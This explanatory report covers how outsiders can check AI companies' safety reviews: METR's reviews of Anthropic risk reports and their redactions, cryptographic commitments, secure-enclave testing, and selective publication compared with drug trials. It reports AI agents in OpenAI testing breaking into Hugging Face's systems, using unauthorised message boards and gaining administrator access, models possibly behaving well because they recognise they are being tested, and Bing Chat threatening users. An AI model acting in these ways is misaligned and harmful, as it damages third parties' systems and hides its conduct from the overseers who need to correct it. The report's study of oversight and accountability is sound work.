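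New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's approach closely, so companies must publish a framework and make similar disclosures about new models. They have only 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. As in California, companies will have much the same grounds for redaction, and requesters may well be refused the confidential filings.

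Illinois's SB 315 goes further by bringing in independent auditors, who can read what a company has redacted and check whether it did what it promised in its framework. This check doesn't show whether a model is safe, because a company can fully comply with a weak framework. Readers will probably get the auditor's conclusions without most of the evidence, since audit files contain the same trade secrets and security details that companies redact elsewhere.

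Congress could override much of this. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic shared a draft federal bill that would have replaced a good deal of state law.

### Reviewers who can read the full report

METR has done most of the published work of this kind. For its first review, METR (2025) read the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation.

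For METR's March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report and a draft of its own internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of the model's misaligned actions leading to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but was much less satisfied with some of the reasoning. In particular, METR thought Anthropic hadn't investigated closely enough whether the model behaved well because it recognised it was being tested.

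METR also judged Anthropic's five redactions. It asked how much the company had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the company had balanced its own interests reasonably against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as intellectual property, and METR found that one of these was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It thought part of another redacted passage could be made public with little harm. None of the redacted text had much influence on METR's conclusions. The public has no comparable opinion from anyone outside the government on the 60 pages the White House withheld.

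Some of METR's doubts disappeared because of evidence that the public still can't see. For example, it had worried that Anthropic's training tasks might reward models for seeking power. Anthropic then shared more about how it had scanned the tasks, and admitted that the scan had failed on 4% of them. METR downgraded the problem from "significant" to "minor". Readers know that METR changed its mind and roughly why, but they have to trust its judgement of the new evidence.

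A reviewer can also agree with a conclusion while rejecting the case for it. METR (2026) reviewed a different section of an Anthropic risk report, on the danger of AI automating research and development. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it found the company's evidence inadequate and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR said it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it. A headline such as "outside reviewer agrees with Anthropic" would be accurate but would omit most of METR's findings.

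The terms of access matter as much as the access itself, and they vary a lot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot with several companies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) sets out different terms for its review of that section of the August report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on broader access, but more of its evidence was redacted.

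| Work | What the reviewers saw | The company's power over the text | How far the company used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to questions | Veto and redaction | METR made one minor point less revealing |
| Pilot with several companies, February to March 2026 | Non-public information from the companies | They could redact, anonymise or withdraw without explanation | They removed some supporting details |
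| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto and redaction | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| Research acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews | Redaction | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A company's veto can distort the public record even if the company never uses it, because readers can't rule out that it has vetoed other reviews. Anthropic reduced this problem in March by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. The pilot offered less protection because a company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR acknowledges that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

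The November assessment is a harder case. METR examined Anthropic's data for about 11 weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. To avoid helping other developers move faster, Anthropic made redactions that prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but he still thought the company had made the right choice.

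Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a description of what speeds up AI research could be valuable to a rival. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff disagreed about some of it. Outsiders can't interpret that evidence for themselves. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

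METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic even though Anthropic controlled the text. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company would rather not have such a finding published, so its publication is decent evidence that these reviews aren't a formality.

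METR doesn't take payment from the companies, but it accepts free use of their models and depends on the companies for access. That access is improving. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". More access also makes a reviewer a more attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

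### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR, an AI safety group, to investigate. According to Fortune (2026), on 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR published a 91-page one with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The two reports are only partly independent, since OpenAI drew on METR and Redwood's work for its report.

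*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigation unusually clearly. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, what instructions they had, and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI added the last question, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour, and set the dates, 26 June to 13 July.

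Some of the most important questions were outside the investigators' scope, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation was any good. The investigators also couldn't pursue OpenAI's public statements that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and that they continued to compromise its systems after 13 July.

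OpenAI also chose the data, though the outside investigators' persistence helped to widen the selection. They had planned to spend two days on site, working from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could easily miss agents that took part in less obvious ways. The investigators asked how OpenAI had built the dataset and recorded its limits in their early drafts. OpenAI invited them back twice, and by the last visit they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

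The larger dataset let the investigators correct mistakes. For instance, they had thought a word in the agents' messages was the name of a project phase, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

They also tested whether the new dataset was reasonably complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any reviewer who depends on files a company has selected could use this method, provided the company supplies a second set of records to check against.

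They couldn't check everything, however:

- They couldn't question the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted it, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to request data, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had redacted the transcripts, though they saw no sign of redaction.
- They couldn't rule out that agents had altered the records. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators thought significant tampering unlikely.
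- They couldn't read most of the material themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of the same model had taken part in the incident. These agents made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 of these quotes in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

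The reviewers also admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their claims, but readers should probably give more weight to what the report states than to its tone, and shouldn't be reassured if it leaves a subject out.

The result is good evidence of what the agents did during one week in July, but much weaker evidence of why they did it or whether they would do it again.

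### Running the tests again

Outsiders can test a released model even if they are not allowed to read its assessment. Open-weight models are best for this because a researcher can download the exact version and keep it, so years from now people can still check CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST lists among its news items. The company behind a closed model can change it without changing the product name, or withdraw it.

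A different result doesn't necessarily mean the original was wrong. Suppose Heron's system card reports that the model solved 60% of 200 private cyber tasks. An independent researcher writes 200 similar tasks, tests the public version on them, and finds that it solves 48%.

She should first ask whether the gap could be chance. If each task is an independent trial, the standard error of the difference is

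√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 200) ≈ 0.05,

or five percentage points. A gap of 12 points is about 2.4 times that, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. (If she had used the same tasks as the laboratory, she could have compared the results task by task, which is more precise.) In AI 800-3, NIST recommends that evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for this kind of analysis. It matters because a score on 200 particular tasks and a model's ability on cyber tasks in general aren't the same thing.

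Next she looks at the safeguards. The laboratory may have tested Heron with its filters off, as CAISI often does, whereas she can only use the version on sale. Heron refused 20 tasks and solved 96 of the other 180, or 53%, so refusals account for nearly half the gap. This comparison isn't quite fair, because models may be more likely to refuse harder or easier tasks.

According to the system card, Heron had several hours for each task, but the outside tester stopped it after 30 minutes to save money. When she reruns the 180 tasks with more time, Heron scores 59%, which is close enough to the laboratory's 60% to make that figure believable.

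If the gap had remained, she would have had two more explanations to consider. The laboratory might have tested an earlier version of the model, since testers often receive one that is still in training. Her tasks might also have been harder than the private ones, which she couldn't have known unless the laboratory had published a sample.

Her first result was also useful, because it suggests that an ordinary user with 30 minutes and the safeguards on would get much less help from Heron than the headline figure implies. She can't rerun a test on a model that the company never releases or has withdrawn after an incident. She also needs to check the company's terms of use, because attempts to bypass a model's safeguards can get an account suspended.

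### Fixing a report's text before release

If CAISI finishes a report on Heron in March but doesn't plan to publish it until the following year, people may suspect that officials softened it in the meantime. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the report in March would let anyone check, with little effort, whether the released text is the same.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The text "abc" always gives a string that starts "ba7816bf", and changing even one letter gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The best general attack needs about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any existing computer could make.

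CAISI would publish a hash of the report in March and keep the report secret. When it released the report, anyone could compute the hash of the released file and compare it with the published one. If they matched, the text would be the same as in March.

The simple version is weak if the secret is easy to guess. If CAISI hashed a one-line verdict, an outsider could hash "Heron passed" and "Heron failed" and see which one matched the published hash. CAISI should therefore add a long random number, *r*, to the report, *m*, and publish *H*(*r*, *m*), where *H* is the hash function. It should reveal *r* only when it releases the report.

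Redaction is a bigger problem, because blacking out a single word changes the hash. CAISI can get around this by hashing the sections separately, each with its own random number. For a report with four sections, it would compute:

- *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄, the hashes of the four sections
- *h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂) and *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄)
- the root, *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄), which is the only value it publishes in March

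To release only section 3, CAISI would publish that section, its random number, *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. A reader could compute *h*₃ from the text and the random number, combine it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, then combine that with *h*₁₂ to get the root. If the root matched the one from March, section 3 would be genuine, and the reader would have learned nothing about the other sections. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree.

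A matching hash proves that a report is unchanged, but the report could still be wrong, because the testers may have made mistakes or lied in March. Publishing a hash also doesn't force CAISI to release the report. CAISI could write one favourable report and one unfavourable one, publish both hashes, and later release whichever report suited it. A public log with one numbered entry for each review would prevent this, provided somebody else kept it so that CAISI couldn't change the dates. The log would also show how many finished reports CAISI had never published.

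### Running an agreed test on a hidden model

A hash only helps once somebody has written a report. A separate problem arises before that, when a laboratory won't hand over its model and the testers won't hand over their questions. Secure hardware offers a way to run the test without either side seeing the other's secrets. The processor creates a protected area, called an enclave, whose contents even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The test would go roughly like this:

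1. The laboratory and the testers agree on a program that asks the questions, marks the answers and outputs only the overall score.
2. The program starts inside the enclave. The processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer can vouch for. Engineers call this attestation.
3. Each side checks the signature and confirms that the agreed program is running.
4. The laboratory sends the encrypted model and the testers send the encrypted questions. Only the enclave has the keys to decrypt them.
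5. The enclave runs the test and signs the score, together with hashes of the model and the questions.

If the hardware is sound, the signed result proves that the agreed program produced this score from this model and these questions. It doesn't prove that the laboratory sells the same model to its customers or that the questions were any good.

Secure mode seems to add little computing time. In a 2024 study of Nvidia's Hopper chips, Zhu and colleagues found that it slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and large models hardly at all. Physical attacks are a more serious concern. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang and colleagues used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors, which let them forge attestations. The attack required physical access to the machine, which a laboratory has when it tests its own model in its own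 data centre, so it would be better to run the test in a neutral building.

In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops open-source software for working with data across organisations. They will study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). They plan to use OpenMined's PySyft software, which, according to ExecutiveGov, lets researchers analyse information without seeing or copying it. Typically, a researcher writes an analysis and sends it to the data's owner, who approves it, runs it on the real data and returns the answer.

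PySyft therefore solves the problem of access more fully than the problem of trust. If the laboratory runs the testers' code on its own ordinary computers, they still have to trust it to do so honestly, unless they combine the software with secure hardware or some other check. The announcement of the agreement gives no results or costs. It describes research that will inform voluntary standards, so it doesn't commit any laboratory to accept such a test.

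### Proving what a model computed

A laboratory can also prove a result mathematically, without asking anyone to trust its hardware. It first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Like a hash, this commitment fixes the weights without revealing them. The laboratory then runs the model on a question, translates the calculation into a large set of equations, and uses them to produce a short "zero-knowledge proof". The proof shows that the model with the committed weights gives that answer to the question. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and a false one has a negligible chance of passing.

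The difficulty is that producing a proof takes a lot of computation. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, though the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, proving the answers to Heron's 120 biology questions would take about 30 hours, which is manageable. But frontier models are probably much larger, and an agent working on a cyber task may produce millions of tokens instead of one answer, so for now these proofs suit short tests of small models.

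Such proofs also show less than people may assume. The laboratory could commit to a safer version of Heron than the one it sells, unless it also supplies proofs with the answers customers receive. A correct proof that Heron refused a dangerous question doesn't show that it would refuse a reworded one.

Random checks are often more practical. Suppose a laboratory hashes 1,000 test transcripts and publishes the root of the hash tree. A reviewer with private access then picks 50 at random and reruns them or compares them with the original logs. If the laboratory had falsified 50 of the 1,000, the reviewer would have about a 93% chance of picking at least one false transcript. Recognizing it as false might still take some skill, because models don't always give the same answer twice. The reviewer must choose the sample after the laboratory publishes the root. Otherwise the laboratory could keep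 those 50 transcripts honest and falsify the rest.

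## How do missing reviews distort research on AI safety?

Reruns and cryptographic proofs test one review at a time, but researchers often want to know about reviews in general, such as how often testers find a serious flaw or whether safeguards are improving. If they work only from published reviews, they have to assume that the unpublished ones are similar. That assumption fails when an agency or company decides what to publish partly based on the results. This selective publication can make a collection of accurate reports misleading.

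### The arithmetic of selective publication

Suppose an agency has completed 1,000 reviews, and 200 contain a serious finding. It publishes 50% of the clean reviews but only 10% of the serious ones, perhaps because companies object more strongly to bad news. The public can then read 400 clean reviews and 20 serious ones.

Another agency might publish a larger share of its serious reviews than of its clean ones, perhaps because its staff think clean results aren't worth writing up or its minister wants to draw attention to a danger. Suppose it publishes 60% of its serious reviews and 10% of its clean ones.

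| | Clean reviews | Serious reviews | Share with a serious finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews, at either agency | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Agency that favours clean reviews: published | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Agency that favours clean reviews: unpublished | 400 | 180 | 31% |
| Agency that favours serious reviews: published | 80 | 120 | 60% |
| Agency that favours serious reviews: unpublished | 720 | 80 | 10% |

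Someone who reads only the published reviews would estimate the rate of serious findings at 5% for one agency and 60% for the other, although the true rate is the same for both. The reviews may all be accurate, so she can't tell whether each estimate is too low or too high unless she knows how each agency chose which reviews to publish.

The error is easiest to calculate with odds:

odds among published reviews = true odds × (share of serious reviews published ÷ share of clean reviews published)

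The true odds of a serious finding are 1 to 4. The agency that favours clean reviews multiplies them by one fifth (0.10 ÷ 0.50), giving 1 to 20. The agency that favours serious reviews multiplies them by six, giving 6 to 4.

How an agency chooses which reviews to publish therefore matters more than how many it publishes. The agency that favours clean reviews publishes 42% of its work, and the resulting estimate is 15 percentage points too low. If it had instead published a random 5% of its reviews, an estimate from those 50 would usually be within about 11 points of the true figure.

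Knowing the total number of reviews also helps a little. If the agency completed 1,000 reviews and published 420, of which 20 were serious, the true share of serious reviews is between 2% (if no unpublished review is serious) and 60% (if all of them are). That range is very wide, but it doesn't depend on guessing the agency's motives.

An agency can also mislead readers by choosing which models to report on, rather than which results. All of CAISI's known reports since the start of 2025 have been about Chinese open-weight models. Even if CAISI published every report on these models, whatever it found, the reports would be a poor sample of frontier models in general.

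### When silence is a bad sign

When a company withholds a result, people often suspect that the result is bad. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed when this suspicion is justified. Suppose every laboratory has a safety score between 0 and 100, all scores are equally likely, and outsiders assume that a laboratory that doesn't publish its score has the average score of all those that don't.

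If every laboratory stays silent, outsiders assume a score of 50. Laboratories that scored above 50 then gain by publishing. Once they do, the average among the silent ones falls to 25, so those that scored between 25 and 50 publish too. The average then falls to 12.5, and so on until only the worst laboratory has no reason to publish. At that point, outsiders can infer almost as much from silence as they would learn from publication.

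This argument holds only if outsiders know that a result exists. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information whose release would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings, such as earnings forecasts. In his model, outsiders can't be sure that the manager knows anything, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

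Suppose a quarter of laboratories never ran the test. With the same scores as before, laboratories that scored below about 33 stay silent. Out of 100 laboratories, 25 have no result and would have averaged 50 if tested, while another 25 are hiding results that average about 17. The average for all 50 is therefore about 33, so a laboratory with that score gains nothing by publishing its result. Outsiders can't tell which silent laboratories are hiding a bad result and which have none to hide. More generally, if *p* is the share of laboratories with no result, the cutoff is 100 × √*p* ÷ (1 + √*p*). When *p* is zero, the cutoff is also zero, which matches Grossman and Milgrom's conclusion.

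Publication can also harm a laboratory, for example by giving rivals a commercial secret. If every laboratory has a result but publishing does harm equivalent to losing 10 points, those that scored below 20 stay silent. A laboratory with a score of 19 would raise its reputation by nine points but lose the equivalent of 10. The argument also assumes that outsiders can trust what a laboratory publishes. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) explicitly assumes that managers can make announcements that others can verify. Outsiders can't easily verify a laboratory's reported score on a private test.

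A laboratory's silence is therefore most suspicious when outsiders know it ran a test, it has published results from the same test before, and publication would reveal no secrets. A government agency's silence is usually weaker evidence of a bad result. CAISI hasn't devoted a report to a closed American model since 2024, so the lack of one on GPT-6 Astra is hardly suspicious. The British government refuses to give a "running commentary" on which models it tests, which leaves outsiders unsure whether a given model was tested, as in Dye's model. METR reduced that uncertainty when it announced one of its reviews of Anthropic's work before finishing it.

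### Evidence from medicine

Outsiders can't measure how selectively agencies publish AI reviews, because they don't have the full set. Medical researchers have been able to measure selective publication for some drugs. Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to support an application. They must specify their methods in advance and report the results whether or not the drug worked.

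*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with the matching journal articles. For the eight older drugs, the researchers used FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained through FOIA.

| | FDA reviews | Journals |
|---|---|---|
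| Number of trials | 74 | 51 |
| Share that appeared positive | 51% | 94% |
| Average effect size | 0.31 | 0.41 |

The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the 36 trials it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that the researchers thought made them look positive, and only 3 were published as the FDA had judged them.

The effect size is the difference between the average results of patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' results varied. It was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data, so doctors who read the journals would have overestimated how well the drugs worked. The drugs still did better than a placebo in the FDA's data.

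Missing trials caused only part of the inflation. In the FDA's figures, leaving out the unpublished trials raised the average effect from 0.31 to 0.37. The rest of the increase, to 0.41, came from differences between the FDA's and the journals' figures for the same trials. The 11 articles that presented a disappointing trial as positive highlighted a favourable result that wasn't the trial's main outcome, and nine of them left out the failed main outcome altogether. Turner and colleagues couldn't determine whether companies hadn't submitted the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

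Even an article that reports a failed trial correctly can have a misleading abstract. In a set of 105 trials, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* found 15 negative trials that journal articles had presented as negative, but five of those articles had abstracts that concluded the treatment was effective. System cards could have the same problem if a company puts a reassuring summary above a worrying table.

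Reporting later improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). The journals inflated the effect size by 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs, and the inflation disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

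Between the older and newer groups of drugs, medical journals had started to require that trials be registered in advance, and Congress had passed a law requiring registration and the reporting of basic results. The researchers think these changes played a major role in the improvement, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of it anyway. It is hard to be sure because the newer group has only four drugs.

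### Oseltamivir and the full trial reports

Governments bought large stocks of the influenza drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu), partly because they believed it would keep people out of hospital. The United States had spent nearly $1.5 billion on it before the 2009 pandemic. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traced most of the official American, European and Australian claims of this benefit to a single 2003 analysis of ten trials by the manufacturer, Roche. The FDA knew about the same trials and had concluded that they didn't show a reduction in complications.

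Doshi and his co-authors belonged to a team from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. They wanted the clinical study reports, which run to hundreds or thousands of pages and include each trial's original plan. Roche promised to release full reports but sent only about 3,200 pages. The researchers obtained tens of thousands more through a freedom-of-information request to the European Medicines Agency. Roche hadn't given the agency full reports on at least 15 trials either, apparently because the agency hadn't expressly asked for them.

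*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), the finished Cochrane review, used 107 study reports on oseltamivir and a similar drug. Oseltamivir shortened adults' symptoms by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It had no significant effect on hospital admissions, and it made nausea and vomiting more common. The trials lacked proper definitions of complications such as pneumonia, so they couldn't show whether oseltamivir prevented them.

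The full study reports corrected what people believed about the oseltamivir trials, but they didn't end the argument, because they couldn't answer questions the trials hadn't been designed to address. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* accepts that the drug shortens symptoms by up to a day in otherwise healthy people. It still recommends the drug for patients in hospital, citing observational studies in which severely ill patients who took it were less likely to die.

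*Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes a German analysis of drug assessments that checked how completely trial documents reported 12 items readers need to judge a trial. Full study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items, compared with 51% for entries in trial registries and 46% for journal articles.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The 32% figure can't be applied to AI. The antidepressant researchers could calculate it because the FDA had a nearly unbiased set of trials to compare with the journals. CAISI has told the public that it has done "more than 40" evaluations, but it hasn't listed the models or the planned tests. A freedom-of-information request that produced one CAISI report would be useful, but it wouldn't show how the published reports differ from the rest.

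The direction of the bias is also less predictable than in drug trials, where the company almost always wants the trial to succeed. An AI laboratory wants its model to score high on coding and low on help with biological weapons. An independent researcher may get more attention for a jailbreak that works than for one that fails. A government may want to publicise the weaknesses of foreign models. These biases won't necessarily cancel out, because they affect different parts of the literature.

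Drug trials also have a main outcome fixed in advance, so the researchers could tell when an article had replaced it. AI testers can choose among many benchmarks, prompts and time limits, and have no common definition of a serious finding. This makes it easier for them to emphasise a convenient result and harder for readers to notice.

Timing also matters more in AI than in medicine. Researchers published the first antidepressant comparison about 20 years after the FDA approved the oldest drug in it, and the findings still mattered to patients. A laboratory may replace an AI model within months. However, outsiders can often rerun tests on a released model, while hardly anyone could afford to repeat trials on 12,564 patients.

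### Measured gaps in AI evaluations

The closest AI equivalent to the antidepressant study is about a leaderboard rather than safety reviews. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people to choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and submit only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were key beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

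Part of such a gain can be real, because one version may be better than the others. But the researchers also tried this on the actual site and found that submitting several versions could help even when the models were identical, because every score includes some luck. If ten identical models each have a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

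*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader audit, covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and roughly 102,000 reported results. In 96.5% of cases, the report lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as a setting that controls how the model generates its answers. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where more than one organisation had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

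These figures cover public benchmark results in the researchers' database, most of them unrelated to government reviews. The database may also lack a second result that exists elsewhere. But the 51.9% figure is a good reason to be careful with a score that only one party has reported, since independent testers often get a noticeably different one.

Evidence about why companies leave things out is rarer. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored reports released with 186 models from 0 to 3 for their detail on bias, privacy, environmental impact and four other subjects. Reports from industry averaged 0.56. Reporting on environmental impact fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023, although companies had shown that they could do it. One developer told the researchers that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad", so they report nothing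 on the environment. Another said their company had played down bias because of the political climate.

Only ten people gave interviews, and the study left out dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. It found that outside evaluators reported in far more detail than developers, but that comparison is biased in the outside evaluators' favor. The researchers found outside papers by searching for evaluations of the subjects the study covered, but they counted developers' reports even if those didn't mention the subjects.

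*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives examples of companies that disclosed less than they had the year before, including OpenAI, which named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) tried to put published information about several models into one table and had to estimate 13 of the 70 basic values. None of these studies measures how often a laboratory or government suppresses a serious safety finding, and there doesn't seem to be a published estimate.

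### What this does to research

Missing details make disagreements hard to resolve. The researcher who checked the cyber score of Heron, the imaginary model, could explain her lower result partly because the system card included the time limit for each task. Without such details, neither she nor her readers could tell whether the lower result came from a mistake or a difference in method.

Missing results probably also lead people to repeat each other's work, though nobody seems to have measured how much. *Reproducibility* (2025) attributes the scarcity of negative results in AI partly to rejection by journals and a lack of citations, which make writing them up a poor use of a researcher's time. A team that spends a month on an attack that doesn't work may therefore publish nothing, and the next team will try the same attack. Repetition is valuable when both teams publish, because others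 can compare the results, but two unpublished attempts take just as much work and add nothing to the public record.

Researchers without access to full reviews rely on the laboratories' summaries. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), system cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. A company may also publish nothing after a failure. After Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, the chatbot sometimes sent users aggressive and threatening messages. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that Microsoft never published a report on what happened, so researchers had to study the episode from users' accounts.

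Checking a company's documents against one another only partly solves this. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that selective disclosure is harder to sustain when a model's documentation, usage policy and licence have to agree. Comparing them would expose some contradictions, but all three can agree and still omit the same bad result. The paper also recommends outside audits, which are more likely to find it.

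Relying on a few summaries can also make evidence look stronger than it is. If ten papers take Heron's biology score from the same system card, they all share one source. The official claims about Tamiflu likewise came mostly from one analysis.

Missing reviews also let mistakes spread, because readers can't check claims against the original. *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a critical essay on the drug trials, gives the number of unpublished trials in the 2008 study as 26, or 31% of 74. The correct number is 23, and 26 would be 35%. Anyone can find this error quickly because the original article is available. If a newspaper made a similar error about an unpublished CAISI report, readers couldn't check it, and later articles would probably repeat it. Some people have already misreported CAISI's count of completed evaluations as a count of published ones, even though NIST's original wording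 is public.

### How to report incomplete evidence

Researchers can't always fill these gaps, but they can describe them accurately. The phrase "no data are available" can mean several quite different things:

| What happened | What to write |
|---|---|
| The agency refused | "NIST withheld the scores on 4 November, citing Exemption 4." |
| The agency searched and found nothing | "NIST said it had no record of a final report." |
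| The agency didn't answer | "NIST had not replied by 1 December." |
| The researcher searched public sources | "We found no score on NIST's website or in the system card." |
| Nobody asked or looked | "We did not ask UK AISI, and we did not search sources in Chinese." |

The last line is the easiest to leave out, but it is often the most useful because the next researcher can see from it where to start. It also keeps readers from treating an incomplete search as evidence that nothing exists.

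Medical researchers offer good models for searching for unpublished evidence and reporting what is missing. Before concluding that a trial was unpublished, Turner and colleagues searched databases and review articles, contacted the company, and finally sent it a certified letter with a deadline, and they described all of these steps. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* reports which six drugs its FOIA request covered, and that the FDA's files lacked a key figure for nine trials that had failed to show a significant benefit. The researchers found data for four of the nine on a company's website. Readers therefore know that data for the other five are missing, and that those trials are more likely to be unfavourable than the average trial.

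Doshi and colleagues published a dated table of Roche's reasons for refusing their requests, with a reply to each. The table shows that the reasons changed over time, which readers could not have learned from "the company declined." They also explained that they had refused a confidentiality agreement because it would have prevented them from disclosing the data and even the agreement's existence. AI researchers who accept such terms should try to keep the right to disclose that they signed an agreement and what kinds of findings it restricts. If a developer replaces private details with a third party's statement, as McCaslin and colleagues allow, researchers who rely on that statement should say so in their article.

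Every figure also needs a date, its original source and the exact version of the model. A researcher who has seen only a news report about a review should cite the news report, not the review.

Finally, researchers can calculate how much the missing reviews could change their conclusion. Suppose an agency has completed 40 reviews and published seven, two of which contain a serious finding. That is 29% of the published reviews, but the share among all 40 could be anywhere from 5% to 88%. For it to be 50%, the agency would have to be two and a half times as likely to publish a clean review as one with a serious finding. Readers can then judge whether that is plausible.

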